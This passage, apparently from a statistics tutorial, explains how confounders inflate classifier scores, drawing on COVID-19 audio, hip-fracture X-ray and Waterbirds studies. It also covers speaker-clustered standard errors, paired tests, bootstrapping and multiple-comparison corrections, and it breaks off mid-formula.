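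The target can be any population with known cell shares. Researchers can also use weights to test whether a difference in scores between strata comes from some third variable. If the people on microphone A are older, and the classifier does worse with older voices, its accuracy will be lower on A even if the microphone makes no difference. The researcher can weight the recordings so that both strata have the same age distribution and see whether the gap closes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend such weighted comparisons alongside the plain ones. They show that even the best possible model generally scores differently in strata whose data differ. They also warn that if selection affected who entered the data, both kinds of comparison can mislead unless the researcher makes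 explicit assumptions about that selection.

### What a pooled AUC adds together

Because the AUC also compares cases from different strata, it is a weighted sum over pairs of strata:

AUC = sum over z and z′ of P(z|Y=1) × P(z′|Y=0) × AUC(z, z′)

AUC(z, z′) is the probability that a random positive case from stratum z scores higher than a random negative case from stratum z′. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove this formula in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* and call the terms that compare different strata "xAUC".

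Suppose a depression detector responds a little to the voice and a lot to the microphone. Among people on the same microphone, its AUC is 0.60. The probability that a depressed person scores higher than a healthy person is 0.95 when the depressed person is on microphone A and the healthy person is on B, and 0.13 when the microphones are swapped. Suppose also that half the people are depressed, half use microphone A and half use B, and let b be the proportion of people on A who are depressed. Of all pairs of one depressed and one healthy person, a share of 2b(1 − b) are on the same microphone, b² have the depressed person on A and the healthy person on B, and (1 − b)² have the reverse.

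| b in the test set | Same microphone (0.60) | Depressed on A, healthy on B (0.95) | Depressed on B, healthy on A (0.13) | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% of pairs | 81% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 0.22 |

The detector is the same in all three rows and gives any particular recording the same score. A reader who saw only the 0.88 would think the detector was good, but would think the labels had been swapped after seeing only the 0.22.

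Kallus and Zhou also give a formula for scores that follow a normal distribution in each cell:

AUC(z, z′) = Φ((mean of positives in z − mean of negatives in z′) / √(sum of the two variances))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The numbers in the example arise if the scores in every cell have a standard deviation of 1, depression raises a score by 0.36, and microphone A raises it by 1.97. The microphone shifts the scores more than five times as much as depression does.

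Even in the matched test set, the pooled AUC of 0.57 is lower than the 0.60 within each stratum. Half of the pairs still compare people on different microphones, and on those the AUC averages (0.95 + 0.13)/2 = 0.54. The microphone no longer helps on balance, but it still disturbs the ranking. A researcher who wants to know how well the detector separates people recorded in the same way should average the within-stratum AUCs, which needs no matching:

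within-stratum AUC = sum over z of (n₁ × n₀ × AUC(z, z)) / sum over z of (n₁ × n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases in stratum z. The matched figure is more relevant to a clinic that would apply one threshold to recordings from both microphones.

Within-stratum AUCs can look acceptable even when scores differ greatly between strata. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The model ranked people by how likely they were to stay out of trouble, and its AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among White ones. COMPAS's developer had defended the tool by citing similar AUCs within each group. But the model ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above White defendants who reoffended only 60% of the time, while it ranked White defendants who did not reoffend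 above Black defendants who reoffended 81% of the time.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in classifiers of toxic comments, which tend to give high scores to harmless comments that mention a frequently attacked group. It uses one AUC computed among the comments that mention the group and two that compare those comments with the rest of the data. If toxic comments from the rest of the data often score lower than harmless comments about the group, a single threshold will wrongly flag some of those harmless comments as toxic.

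They also compare cases with the same label. Their average equality gap is one half minus the probability that a positive case from outside the stratum scores higher than a positive case from within it. In the microphone example, a depressed person on A outscores a depressed person on B 92% of the time, so the gap for microphone A is 0.42, out of a possible 0.5. Because the compared cases share a label, the gap is a more direct sign of reliance than any comparison of accuracies. However, it can miss a difference in spread, because the gap is zero when the scores in one stratum vary more widely around the same average.

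### Detecting COVID-19 from a voice recording

By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers on using AI to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a PCR test. Each person read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed.

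The volunteers came from two programmes. REACT tested a random sample of patients registered with the National Health Service, whereas most people in the government's Test and Trace service took a test because they had symptoms. The resulting sample looked like this:

| Share of all participants | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

Among the infected participants, 96% had symptoms, compared with 27% of the others. Coppock and colleagues took 65% and 20% as realistic figures for the general population. Recruiting people by symptoms made the symptoms of COVID-19 look more informative than they are. It can also create associations between infection and traits that the disease does not cause, such as age or gender, if these affect who volunteers. Symptoms are partly an effect of the disease, so whether they count as a confounder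 is debatable, as a later section discusses. Coppock and colleagues wanted to exclude the effect of symptoms because people can report a cough without AI.

They fixed the analysis and the data splits in advance and trained three kinds of classifier: a transformer that takes spectrograms as input, a Bayesian neural network, and a support vector machine. The table gives the classifiers' AUCs for the spoken sentence, which worked best. The "standard" test set holds out selected regions, ethnicities and first languages, and the "later" one contains people who joined after 29 November 2021.

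| Training set | Test set | People with and without COVID-19 | Transformer | Bayesian network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3,514 and 6,663 | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.796 |
| Standard | Standard | 3,820 and 7,301 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.732 |
| Standard | Matched | 907 and 907 | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.596 |
| Standard | Later | 10,315 and 20,509 | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.766 |
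| Standard | Later, matched | 2,098 and 2,098 | 0.621 | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Matched | Standard | 3,820 and 7,301 | 0.760 | 0.767 | 0.714 |
| Matched | Matched | 907 and 907 | 0.635 | 0.634 | 0.600 |
| Matched | Later | 10,315 and 20,509 | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| Matched | Later, matched | 2,098 and 2,098 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.597 |

For the matched test set, Coppock and colleagues balanced infected and uninfected people within every combination of recruitment programme, gender, ten-year age band and six yes-or-no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and any symptom. The transformer's AUC was 0.619 on this set, compared with 0.846 on the random split.

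Those two figures come from classifiers trained on different data, so they are not quite comparable. The later participants allow a fairer comparison, because the same classifier scored 0.818 on all of them and 0.621 on a matched subset, which is almost as large a drop. None of the people in the random test set were in the training set, and holding out regions, languages or later dates lowered the AUC only a little. All these people were recruited in the same way, so a speaker-independent test could not expose the problem.

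Matching also raised the share of people with symptoms from 51% in the whole sample to about 93% in the matched set. The AUC of 0.619 therefore mainly measures how well the classifier distinguishes COVID-19 from other causes of a cough or sore throat, which may be a harder task even without confounding.

Coppock and colleagues then computed the AUC separately in the 88 matched strata that had at least ten people with each label. The 95% confidence interval included 0.62 in 84 of them, almost exactly the number expected if the true AUC were 0.62 in every stratum. But this check could miss quite large differences between individual strata, because with only ten people with each label, an interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.87.

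A classifier trained on confounded data might fail to learn a real acoustic sign of the disease because symptoms are easier to detect. To test this, Coppock and colleagues retrained their classifiers on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people, matched on age, gender, smoking and several symptoms and conditions. The transformer's AUC rose slightly on one matched test set, to 0.635, and fell slightly on the other, to 0.604. Retraining should have revealed a strong acoustic sign if there was one, but a weak sign might need more data, since the matched training set was only a fifth the size of the standard one.

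The retrained transformer still scored 0.760 on the standard test set, far above its 0.635 on the matched one. Its output must therefore still have varied with symptoms or with something that accompanies them, which could be the recruitment programme, since that was not matched in training. After matching, a confounder no longer predicts the label on its own in the training data, but the classifier may still respond to it.

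Coppock and colleagues tested whether audio improves on asking people how they feel. They selected test cases to resemble the general population and compared the audio transformer with a random forest that used reported symptoms and personal details such as age. The AUC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for the questionnaire and 0.787 for the two combined. In an external dataset, the questionnaire again did better than audio, by 0.81 to 0.68.

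Adding audio to the questionnaire gives a small but statistically clear gain, so the "no evidence" in the paper's title is a little stronger than these figures support. The title is based on a further calculation that weighed infections prevented against the cost of isolating people needlessly. In that calculation, adding audio helped at some infection rates and costs and hurt at others.

A single yes-or-no question about symptoms does about as well as the audio classifier in both unmatched populations. Among the recruits, the question has an AUC of 0.85 and audio has 0.846 on the random split. In the general population, the question has 0.73 and audio has 0.733. The audio classifier does better only after matching, when the question's AUC is exactly 0.50. The similarity before matching could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the classifier mostly detects whether somebody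 is ill.

The 0.62 could reflect the disease or something nobody recorded, such as background noise or an unreported symptom. Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to find out which.

- They built a deliberately weak classifier, which used only the 14 main directions in which recordings of uninfected people vary. They chose that number by checking how many the classifier needed to tell coughing from laughing, which they took to be an easier task than detecting COVID-19. They reasoned that anything so crude a classifier got right was probably due to confounding, and removed those people from the matched test set. On the rest, the transformer's UAR was 0.51, or chance.
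- They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If the classifier detected only COVID-19, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50. The AUC of the support vector machine fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and they attribute the remaining 0.05 to unmeasured confounders.

Neither result is conclusive, as Coppock and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the cases that one classifier gets right will lower the score of any other classifier that tends to agree with it, whether they agree because of a confounder or because of the disease. The replacement test has a similar weakness. If COVID-19 makes people hoarse, the nearest match for a hoarse patient is a hoarse person without the disease, and the AUC would stay above 0.50 even with no confounder.

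### Hip fractures and the choice of matching variables

A matched test set controls only for the variables that the researcher matched. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) showed how much this matters in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They trained a classifier on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group and tested it on 5,970 others, of which 207 showed a fracture. From the same images, they could identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Hospital variables such as these predicted fractures better without the image (AUC 0.89) than the image alone did (AUC 0.78).

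With so many variables, few patients match exactly. Badgeley and colleagues instead calculated how much every patient with a fracture differed from every patient without one, and paired each fracture with the most similar control not yet taken. They did this for increasingly long lists of variables:

| Controls | X-rays in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
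| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random controls show that the smaller test set and the higher proportion of fractures did not lower the AUC. A researcher who had matched only on age and sex, the most common choices, would have concluded that the classifier was sound, even though it was no better than chance with full matching.

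Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their classifier was detecting the circumstances of a fracture rather than the fracture itself. Matching could also have lowered the score by making the controls harder to classify, since the closest controls are people who fell, were in pain and needed an urgent scan, and some of them had other injuries that are hard to tell from a fracture. But matching had no effect on an earlier classifier by Gale and colleagues in Australia, which had an AUC of 0.99 with both random and matched controls. That test was less strict because the Australian data had fewer variables to match. The Australian classifier was also trained on far more fractures and used a high-resolution close-up of the hip joint. The New York classifier shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers, which may have left little trace of a thin crack. Its AUC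 of 0.52 therefore shows that this one classifier was weak, not that X-rays lack the information needed to detect a fracture.

Later work confirms that patient records can predict hip fractures well without any image. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* used registry data on 3.5 million Swedish adults aged 50 and over to predict who would break a hip within a year, with an AUC of 0.89. A simpler version with 35 variables reached 0.88. Predicting a future fracture differs from finding one on an X-ray, but these results suggest that an image classifier could score well in a mixed population just by inferring age, frailty and medical history.

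### Waterbirds and the worst cell

Image researchers more often report the score of the worst cell than a matched average. The practice owes much to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who created a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the confounder. The 4,795 training images fall into four very unequal cells, with counts given by Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*:

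| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the test set is matched. Researchers in this field call a cell a "group", and "worst-group accuracy" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, which minimises the average error, with group DRO, which minimises the error in whichever cell currently has the highest error. To prevent a network from fitting its training data perfectly, they also tried either strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. Accuracies are in per cent.

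| Setting | Standard, average | Standard, worst cell | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Under standard training, the worst cell's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%, while the average fell by less than four points. The average fell so little because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the test cells by their shares of the training data, as Roder and Schweighofer explain. This is reweighting in the opposite direction, from a matched test set back to the confounded mix. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so an accuracy of 60% in that cell would take only half a point off the average. Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted accuracy on the test images. In their experiments, standard training scored 93.6% overall and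 74.9% in the worst cell.

The worst cell's accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy for any mix of the cells, no matter how the association between label and confounder changes. Worst-cell accuracy can also be used instead of matching when some cells are very small. *DISCO* (2025) reports it for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are associated with contradiction, because an unbiased test set would have required discarding too much data.

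Comparing the two cells with the same label shows whether the confounder affects the score, since only the background differs between them. A low score in one cell is not enough to show this, because waterbirds might be harder to recognise than landbirds on any background.

Recent work has used Waterbirds to test models that were not trained on it. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst cell. *SpurLens* (2025) found gaps between backgrounds in every image-and-text model it examined, but cautions that the models may be reacting to the artificial look of the pasted images. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the data set to illustrate a licensing scheme in which developers must supply statistical evidence that their classifiers do not rely on the background.

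Scores in the worst cell also depend on the training data. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 conflicting images from training, standard training fell to 33.4% in the worst cell, and group DRO, which needs such images, fell to 27.6%. Their method, which cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds, still reached about 92%. The difficulty of the images matters as well as the number in each cell. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), models trained on small, selected sets with identical cell sizes scored 52.2% in the worst cell when the images were difficult and 64.0% when they were easy.

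Such results may not carry over well to other data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared training methods across several datasets and found that the best method on Waterbirds, one of the more valid benchmarks by their criteria, was the second-worst on NICO++. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, judging similarity by how much the confounder adds to the difficulty of the task.

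The worst-cell score is also biased downwards in small test sets, because it takes the lowest of several accuracies that each vary by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of four cells, and each cell has 25 test cases. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will then be about 84% on average. The bias grows with the number of cells, so a researcher who reports the worst-cell score should also give the number of cases in every cell.

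## Testing whether a difference between conditions is real

Suppose a depression detector is right on 80% of the recordings from microphone A and 72% of those from microphone B. Each microphone recorded 20 people, 30 times each, and nobody used both. The gap may come from the microphones, or the people recorded on microphone B may happen to have voices that are harder to classify. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance differences between people would produce.

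### Counting speakers instead of recordings

If all 600 recordings from each microphone were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 600 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 600) = 0.0245

The gap would then be about 3.3 standard errors from zero (z = 0.08 / 0.0245 ≈ 3.3), which happens by chance about one time in a thousand.

Recordings of the same speaker are not independent, however. A detector that misclassifies a hoarse voice once will probably do so again. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between speakers. It is 0 if speakers do not differ, and 1 if the detector is right on either all or none of each speaker's recordings. Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the values of language models, takes from the survey statistician Leslie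 Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of recordings per speaker. With ρ = 0.2 and m = 30, the design effect is 6.8, so the standard error grows by a factor of √6.8, to 0.064, and z falls to 1.25. If the conditions did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five.

The 600 recordings from each microphone therefore give about as much information as 600 / 6.8 = 88 independent ones. Recording the same people 300 times each would raise that number only to 99, and further recordings of them could never raise it above 20 / 0.2 = 100.

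A researcher need not guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error that can be calculated directly from the scores. Let a recording's residual be its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the overall accuracy. Up to a negligible correction, the formula is

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum over speakers of (sum of the speaker's residuals)²)

If a speaker's residuals mostly have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to tests of language models, grouping related questions the way we would group a speaker's recordings. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

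Even a small correlation between observations from the same person matters when each person contributes a lot of data. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) trained a classifier to recognise six activities from smartphone sensors and tested it on 25 people, with roughly 370 observations each. They tested whether its macro F1 score of 0.774 was significantly above a benchmark of 0.755. Treating observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Clustering by person raised these to 0.020 and 0.181. The design effect was about 25, which requires a ρ of only about 0.07 when clusters are this large. In their simulations with strong correlation throughout each cluster, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time.

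Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. With 20 speakers per microphone, it is safer to calculate each speaker's accuracy and compare the two sets of 20 accuracies with a t-test, which allows for small samples.

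The choice of unit, person or recording, also affects descriptions of the data. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, re-examined 1,246 recordings of 68 people with and without a chronic lung disease. The collection's creators had described the two groups as matched on age, but the groups' mean ages differed by 0.73 standard deviations when each person was counted once. Averaging over recordings instead reversed which group seemed older.

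Hong and colleagues advise clustering at the highest level at which units are independent. For conversations between fixed pairs of actors, that level is the pair. The microphones are a further level, but there are only two, so even a clear gap between A and B would show only that these two microphones differ. It would be little evidence about a third.

### Which test fits which comparison

The right test depends on whether the two scores come from the same cases and on how many recordings each speaker contributes.

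| Comparison | One recording per speaker in each condition | Several recordings per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers on the same recordings | McNemar's test for accuracy, paired DeLong test for AUC | Difference for each speaker, or speaker bootstrap |
| One classifier on strata with different speakers | Two-proportion z-test, unpaired DeLong test | t-test on speakers' accuracies, or speaker bootstrap |
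| One classifier on strata with the same speakers | McNemar's test on each speaker's two recordings | Paired t-test on speakers' accuracies, or speaker bootstrap |
| Whether a gap depends on the label or the classifier | Logistic model with an interaction | The same with speaker effects, or speaker bootstrap |

McNemar's test uses only the cases on which two classifiers disagree. Suppose they classify one recording from each of 200 people. Both are right on 150 recordings, only the first on 20, and only the second on 10, so their accuracies are 85% and 80%. If they were equally good, the 30 disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic is (|20 − 10| − 1)² / 30 = 2.7, which gives p = 0.10. An unpaired test of the same accuracies gives p = 0.19, because it ignores that both classifiers were tested on the same easy and difficult recordings. *evalci*, a software library for such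 comparisons (Chandrahas, 2026), uses exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

The DeLong test does the same for AUCs. For each case, it computes the share of cases from the other class that each classifier ranks correctly against it. It uses the variation in these shares to estimate the standard errors of the two AUCs and the correlation between them. Coppock and colleagues used the test to compare their symptom questionnaire with their audio classifier for COVID-19. The paired test gave p = 0.003, even though the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.743 to 0.771 for the questionnaire and 0.717 to 0.748 for audio). Checking whether two intervals overlap is therefore a poor substitute for testing the difference.

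The gain from pairing follows from the variance of a difference:

SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the standard errors are equal and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Some gaps, such as the 39-point fall in the depression experiment by Yeh and colleagues, are well above their standard error however strongly the results cluster by speaker. If the classifier had been right on all or none of each speaker's segments, the 714 test segments would have amounted to only 38 independent cases. Even without pairing, the standard error of the gap would then be about 8.4 percentage points, less than a quarter of the gap.

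### Resampling speakers

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data, and it works for any score, including AUC and UAR. Drawing individual recordings would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that the intervals come out too narrow, and recommends drawing whole speakers:

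1. Draw speakers at random with replacement, as many as there are in the stratum, and take all the recordings of each. A speaker drawn twice counts twice.
2. Calculate both scores and their difference.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form a 95% interval.

If different people used the two microphones, the researcher draws speakers from each stratum separately. If the same people used both, or if the researcher is comparing two classifiers, both scores have to come from the same draw of speakers so that each speaker's difficulty cancels out. In nested data, drawing depressed and healthy speakers separately keeps both classes in every sample.

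Resampling speakers is now common practice in speech research. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples speakers 1,000 times to judge what a speech recogniser's internal features contain about the melody and rhythm of speech. Kafentzis and Arvaniti resampled participants in the same way. Their acoustic classifier had an AUC of 0.717 on about two dozen age-matched pairs, but the interval ran from 0.552 to 0.859.

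With very few speakers, the percentile interval is too narrow. For an average over six speakers with normally distributed values, it is about 30% narrower than the correct interval from a t-test.

### Modelling the interaction between label and confounder

Comparing accuracy between strata can miss a confounder entirely. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 92% of aligned cases and 55% of conflicting ones. If the test set has equal numbers in all four cells, the classifier's accuracy is 73.5% on both microphones, because on each microphone it does well on one label and badly on the other. Testing for this pattern requires a statistical model that includes the label.

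A mixed-effects logistic model describes the probability that the classifier is right on a recording:

log(P(right) / P(wrong)) = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂Z + b₃YZ + u

Y is 1 for depressed people and 0 for others, and Z is 1 for microphone A and 0 for B. Each speaker has their own adjustment, u, which is assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean zero. It accounts for the correlation between recordings from the same speaker.

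The coefficient b₂ is the effect of microphone A on healthy people's recordings, and b₂ + b₃ is its effect on depressed people's, so the interaction b₃ is the difference between the two effects. Without the speaker term, the log odds of a correct answer are 2.44 for an accuracy of 92% and 0.20 for 55%. Microphone A raises the log odds by 2.24 for depressed people and lowers them by 2.24 for healthy people, so b₃ = 4.48. If b₃ is clearly above zero, the microphone shifts the classifier's answers towards the label that accompanied it in training.

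If speakers used both microphones, the model should also let the microphone's effect vary by speaker, through a second speaker term multiplied by Z. If everyone read the same sentences, the model also needs an adjustment for each sentence. The model cannot estimate the interaction if a cell is empty, and some cells are always empty when the confounder is the speaker and each speaker has one label.

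Interactions depend on the scale. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 94%, but smaller in log odds (0.41 against 0.55). The researcher should therefore also report the model's predicted accuracy for each cell.

Official guidance has begun to recommend mixed models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied them to 22 language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish accuracy on the particular questions in a test from accuracy on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, two models may differ significantly in the first kind of accuracy but not the second. The same distinction applies between the 20 people recorded on a microphone and everyone who might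 use it. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a Bayesian framework of the same family, for data with several levels of nesting.

### Why "significant here, not significant there" is not a test

Researchers often test a classifier separately in each stratum and compare which results are significant, but this doesn't test whether the strata differ. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 10 points on microphone A and by 5 points on B, each with a standard error of 4. The first gain is significant (z = 2.5) and the second is not (z = 1.25), but this doesn't show that the method works only on A. The gains differ by 5 points with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so z for the difference is only 0.88, and the data are quite compatible with equal gains.

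Showing that a gain differs between strata requires a test of the difference between the two gains, either as an interaction in a model or by bootstrap. Testing each gain separately and comparing which are significant can mislead, especially when the strata differ in size, because the same gain can be significant among 500 people and not among 50.

### Cross-validation folds are not independent

A t-test on the ten differences between two methods from ten-fold cross-validation is unreliable because it assumes the differences are independent, and the ten models learned from nearly the same data. Any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases, and an unusual speaker affects nine of the ten models. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold result without bias for every distribution of data. The variance depends partly on how strongly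 errors in different folds are correlated, and a single run of cross-validation does not give enough information to estimate that correlation separately.

In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio had proposed an approximate correction for repeated random splits, which researchers also use for k-fold cross-validation:

variance of the mean difference ≈ (1/J + n_test / n_train) × s²

J is the number of splits, and s² is the variance of the J differences. The ordinary t-test uses 1/J alone. With ten folds, the correction makes the standard error 1.45 times as large as in the ordinary test. With five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, J is 50 and the correction makes the standard error 3.7 times as large as in the ordinary test. Repeating cross-validation reduces the noise from random splitting but doesn't add speakers.

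The correction concerns the training method rather than one trained model, since training on a new collection would produce a different model. Bootstrapping speakers from saved predictions treats the models as fixed, so it leaves out this variation. Hong and colleagues limit their method to a fixed model with separate test data and leave cross-validation to future work. Pooled leave-one-speaker-out scores also carry the bias described earlier, which no standard error corrects.

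The spread that a paper prints after "±" is often not a standard error. In the emotion audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, the spread for EmoFormer's accuracy on SAVEE is 1.13 points with overlapping speakers and 12.28 with new ones. The first is the standard deviation over three random seeds, each with its own split, and the second is over four test speakers. In another table, the accuracy of three convolutional networks on new speakers in EMO-DB is 54.43 ± 1.26. According to the caption, the spread is over folds, but 1.26 is exactly the standard deviation of the three networks' averages. For two of those networks, the spread over folds was 5.66 and 7.39.

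### One speaker out of six

*Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (Muller and Roberts, November 2026) shows how much a result can depend on one person. Muller and Roberts adapted speech recognisers to people with dysarthria by training small add-on components in some of the layers. They measured the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100 characters of correct text. The task is transcription rather than classification, but the statistical problem is the same.

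In one experiment, adapting the upper third of the encoder layers in the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR reduced the error rate from 32.06 to 29.88, a benefit of 2.18 points, on 5,388 Mandarin utterances from six new speakers. Excluding one speaker, whose errors increased with every version of the adaptation, would have raised the benefit to 5.53 points, while excluding a different speaker instead would have lowered it to 0.69.

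The 95% interval for the benefit runs from −4.60 to 6.78 points, so even with thousands of utterances it is unclear whether the adaptation helps. Muller and Roberts kept the one speaker whose results disagreed with the rest, because dropping that speaker would have multiplied the apparent benefit by 2.5. In an English collection with five test speakers, the benefit was 7.54 points, with an interval of 3.83 to 11.53.

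They also varied the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In an earlier version with one training run, adapting the upper third beat adapting the middle third by 1.52 points, with an interval of 0.54 to 2.27. Over three seeds, the advantage was 0.26, 1.43 and 0.81 points. The interval for their average, which accounts for variation across both speakers and seeds, runs from −1.86 to 2.06. Because this interval includes zero, the three runs don't support the conclusion that the single run would have supported. More seeds would help little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the speakers.

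The result also depended on how speakers were weighted. When Muller and Roberts pooled the text, adapting the upper third of the layers beat adapting all of them by 1.31 points, and the interval excluded zero. With every speaker weighted equally, the advantage fell to 0.98 points and the interval included zero. The one speaker who did better with all layers adapted had contributed little text, and so had little effect on the pooled result.

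For a second recogniser, Whisper-small, adapting the upper third of the layers was 3.40 points worse than adapting all of them. Muller and Roberts tested directly whether the two recognisers differ in this respect, using the same resampled speakers for both. The difference was 4.71 points, with an interval of 2.89 to 6.17, and was in the same direction for all six speakers.

With so few speakers, Muller and Roberts also used an exact test. If the recognisers did not differ, each speaker's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. All six observed differences had the same sign, which happens in only two of these patterns, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. This is the smallest p-value possible with six speakers, and with five the smallest is 0.0625. Correcting for the three main hypotheses raises 0.031 to 0.094. They also chose this comparison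 as their primary one only after an earlier version had named another. The evidence is consistent across methods, but it comes from six speakers and one collection.

### Many strata

Testing 20 strata at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of M p-values with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the p-values before that point count as findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/M, and counts that p-value and all smaller ones as findings.

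Suppose five strata give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.40. Holm's thresholds begin with 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two strata pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. Holm suits a claim that a particular stratum has a problem, while Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding strata to investigate further. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg for 52 tests of whether pronunciation measures follow the severity of dysarthria within a collection, and 43 remain significant, of which perhaps two are false alarms.

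A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, though all three would have been significant in an uncorrected two-proportion test. Chandrahas had only the total scores and could not pair the models' answers by question, so three is probably an overestimate.

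The downward bias of the worst score also grows with the number of strata. In the earlier example, where the true accuracy is 90% and each stratum has 25 cases, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 78% with 20 strata, instead of 84% with four. Bootstrapping the minimum does not remove this bias, because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. The researcher can instead identify the worst stratum using half of the test speakers and measure its accuracy on the other half.

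Shrinkage gives a more stable estimate for every stratum at once by pulling small strata towards the overall average:

adjusted accuracy = w × stratum accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

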